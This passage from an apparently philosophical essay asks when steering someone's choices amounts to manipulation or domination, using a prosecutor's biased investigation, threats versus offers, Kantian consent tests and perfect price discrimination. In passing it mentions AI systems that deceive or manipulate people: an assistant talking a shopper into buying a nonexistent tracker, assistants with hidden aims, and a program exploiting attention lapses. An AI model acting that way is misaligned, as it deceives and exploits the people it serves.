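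With no investigation, she acquits everyone. If the investigation always revealed the truth, she would convict 30% of defendants. To do better, the prosecutor needs an investigation that incriminates some innocent people too. Suppose it incriminates every guilty defendant and a share *q* of the innocent ones. When the judge sees an incriminating result, the probability of guilt is

0.3/(0.3 + 0.7*q*)

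This is at least 1/2 when 0.7*q* is at most 0.3, so the highest *q* he can use is 3/7. With that *q*, the results for 100 defendants are as follows.

| | Incriminated and convicted | Cleared and acquitted |
|---|---|---|
| 30 guilty | 30 | 0 |
| 70 innocent | 30 | 40 |

The judge convicts 60% of defendants, although she knows that 70% are innocent. No other investigation could lead to more convictions. She convicts a group only if at least half of it is guilty, and only 30 of every 100 defendants are guilty, so she can't convict more than 60.

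The judge reaches the right verdict in 70 of 100 cases: she convicts 30 guilty people and acquits 40 innocent ones. She would also have been right in 70 cases if she had acquitted everyone without an investigation. So the investigation doesn't make her more accurate, and only the prosecutor gains from it.

He manages this because he can predict her. Suppose he didn't know whether she required a 50% or an 80% probability of guilt to convict, and thought the two equally likely. If he kept the old design, she would convict either 60% of defendants or none, an average of 30%. If he designed the investigation so that 80% of the people it incriminated were guilty, she would convict 37.5% either way. He would choose the second design, and if she required only 50%, her verdicts would be right in 92.5% of cases.

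Like the omniscient driver in Chicken, the judge also loses because she cannot commit to anything other than her best response. If she could bind herself in advance to convict only when guilt is at least 90% likely, the prosecutor's best investigation would incriminate the 30 guilty people and about 3 innocent ones, and she would be right in about 97% of cases. Without that commitment, she will convict whenever the evidence makes guilt more likely than not, because that is her best response to it.

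### Harm, deception and bypassed reasoning

Harm to the person steered is an obvious sign that something is wrong, but it isn't present in every case. The blackmailer's victim is harmed, and so is the shopper whom an assistant talks into buying a tracker that doesn't exist. The kind master's slave, however, may live better than many free people. The prosecutor leaves the judge no worse off than no investigation would have, but much worse off than an honest attempt to find the truth would have. The people he clearly harms are the 30 innocent defendants, whose consent neither he nor the judge needs.

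A test based on deception does no better on these two cases, because neither the master nor the prosecutor deceives anyone. It fits the assistants whose aim is hidden, but people can also manipulate one another openly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* gives examples such as nagging someone until he gives in and making it clear that one will sulk if he doesn't.

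According to *Interpersonal Manipulation*, the most influential account widens deception into trickery. A manipulator tries to get someone to believe, want or feel something that the manipulator thinks is a mistake. This covers a guilt trip as well as a lie. The prosecutor doesn't count as a manipulator, because the judge ends up thinking that guilt is 50% likely, which it is. The account depends on what the influencer intends, as *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation* (Werner, 2024) points out about the philosopher Robert Noggle's version. That makes it hard to apply to programs like the one that kept the investors' money in the trust game. That program presumably had no opinion about what investors ought to believe, so any manipulation would have to come from the people who trained it.

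A third proposal is that manipulation bypasses a person's reasoning. This fits the neuroscientists who press a button to make Plum more selfish, and the program that timed its rare shapes to appear when people's attention lapsed. It doesn't fit the blackmailer, who needs her victim to reason well, or the prosecutor, whose plan would fail if the judge were bad at probability.

Carter's measure of freedom misses many of these cases too. If someone falsely tells a woman that a door is locked, she stays in the room, but on Carter's view she is still free to leave, since the door would open if she tried it. Advertising and emotional propaganda usually leave this kind of freedom intact, though Carter can still object to them on other grounds. Pettit counts the lie about the door as interference because it misrepresents an option. His account seems more useful here, since a predictor who can choose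 the right lie rarely needs to restrain anyone physically.

### Threats, offers and the baseline

The bandit threatens and the shopkeeper offers, and many people would say that this is the real difference between them. Carter, following the philosopher Hillel Steiner, notes that threats and offers change people's minds in the same way, by altering how the options compare. A driver who would ignore a $10 fine for parking in a certain space might well stay away for a reward of $10,000. If being hard to resist made steering wrong, the reward would be worse than the fine.

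A threat usually makes some combination of actions impossible, such as keeping both one's money and one's life, while an offer usually adds one. Telling them apart therefore depends on what the person's options were before. In his essay *Coercion* (1969), Nozick took the normal and expected course of events as the baseline. A proposal is a threat if it makes the consequences of the person's action worse than they would have been in that course of events, and an offer if it makes them better.

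Nozick saw that "expected" can mean either what usually happens or what morally ought to happen. Suppose a slave owner beats a slave every morning and one day proposes to skip the beating if the slave does a certain job. The proposal is an offer compared with an ordinary morning, but a threat compared with how the owner ought to behave. Nozick suggested using whichever baseline the slave would prefer, which makes the proposal a threat.

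This gives the right answer, but only by relying on a moral judgement about what the owner owes the slave. The same is true when a kind master offers her slave a free evening if he will sing for her guests. Her offer is generous only if the evening was hers to give. So the distinction separates bandits from shopkeepers well, because people broadly agree about what belongs to whom, but it helps least when they disagree about that.

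The prosecutor makes neither threats nor offers. Kamenica (2019) distinguishes persuasion, which works by providing information, from incentives such as payments and threats of violence. But asking whether the prosecutor treats the judge fairly raises a similar problem. She loses nothing compared with having no investigation, but if she is entitled to the best evidence available, he deprives her of 30 correct verdicts in every 100.

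The division of the gains doesn't reliably show whether one person dominates another. An unequal division does count against the prosecutor, who takes everything, and Press and Dyson's extortioner, who takes three-quarters. But the kind master dominates her slave even if she gains nothing from him, and someone who finds a valuable painting at a flea market may gain far more than the seller without having steered anybody.

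### Answering back and being used

The slave can't refuse his master's power, appeal against it or leave, whereas the customer who wants rye can go to the supermarket. The slave's lack of recourse distinguishes the two cases, and it is close to what Pettit means by uncontrolled power. Simpson explains control with the example of a drinker who gives a friend the key to his alcohol cabinet and makes the friend promise to return it only on 24 hours' notice. When the drinker wants a drink at once, the friend stops him, but on terms the drinker set. A person could likewise let a predictor steer them, for instance towards more exercise, without being dominated, provided they could end the arrangement.

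The judge is somewhere in between. She can acquit anyone she likes, and the prosecutor can't punish her for it. But she can't order a better investigation, and she would make more mistakes if she acquitted people whom the evidence makes more likely guilty than innocent, so she has no good reason to refuse him.

This test is less useful for detecting manipulation. The victim of a confidence trick can walk away at any moment but doesn't, because he doesn't know he should. In such cases, one has to go back to asking whether the person was deceived.

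Immanuel Kant's test covers some of both. In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), he wrote that one should never treat people merely as a means, but always at the same time as ends in themselves. The word "merely" matters because a passenger who uses a bus driver as a means of getting to work does the driver no wrong. Kant's example of a violation is a man who borrows money on a promise he knows he won't keep. The lender can't possibly agree to this treatment, because the plan works only if he doesn't know about it.

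One test is whether the other person could know the plan and still go along with it. The cinnamon buns pass and the hidden assistants fail. The prosecutor passes with respect to the judge, who knows everything and has no reason to act differently. He fails with respect to the innocent defendants he gets convicted to improve his figures, who could hardly agree to it. Blackmail is harder for the test, because the victim knows the plan and does go along with it. The test therefore has to exclude agreement under threat, which brings back the problem of the baseline.

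The kind master may never use her slave for anything, so it is hard to say that she uses him merely as a means. A Kantian could answer that owning a person already fails to respect him as an end in himself. That is plausible, but the objection is then to her position, as Pettit's is, rather than to anything she does with him.

### Trading with someone who can predict you

The best argument for treating steering people through their goals as ordinary cooperation is that people have few better ways to get one another to do things. An employer who wants work done offers wages, and a baker who wants money bakes what people like. In *The Wealth of Nations* (1776), Adam Smith remarked that only a beggar chooses to depend mainly on the benevolence of others, and that everyone else gets their dinner by appealing to the self-interest of the butcher and the baker. The kind master's slave is in a similar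 position to the beggar. Good prediction also helps both sides, since a shopkeeper who knows what her customers want throws away less bread and disappoints fewer people.

The argument assumes that both sides gain from any trade they agree to. That is usually true, but either side may gain very little. Suppose a coat costs a seller $40. Half of his customers would pay up to $80 for it and half up to $100, and he can't tell which are which. At $100, he sells to half of them and makes an average profit of $30 per customer. At $80, he sells to all of them and makes $40 per customer. So he charges $80, and the customers who would have paid $100 each gain $20.

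If the seller could predict exactly what each customer would pay, he would charge the keener ones $100 and make an average of $50. They would still agree to buy, and he wouldn't have lied, but they would gain almost nothing. They couldn't bargain him down by pretending to lose interest, because he would know they were pretending. This is the strongest objection to treating one-sided prediction as ordinary trade. In most trades, neither side knows how far the other would go, which protects them both, and a good enough predictor takes that protection from the other side while keeping its own.

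The objection has limits. If half the customers would pay only $60 for the coat, a seller who couldn't tell which ones would charge everyone $100 and lose those sales, whereas a seller who could predict them would sell them the coat for $60. Competition also matters. If two sellers can both predict that a customer would pay $100, each will undercut the other until the price is close to $40, and the customer will keep nearly all of the $60 gain while being just as predictable.

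Competition can help the judge in the same way. Suppose a defence lawyer could order a further test that showed which of the 60 people incriminated by the prosecutor's investigation were guilty. The lawyer would want the test because it would clear 30 of them. The judge would then be right every time, even though both lawyers could predict her perfectly.

So a predictable person can benefit from being steered if the steerer has rivals. But a seller who can shut out his rivals whenever he likes can remove his customers' options. If the customers need what he sells to live their own lives, that power is domination in Pettit's sense, even if he never uses it and keeps charging $40.
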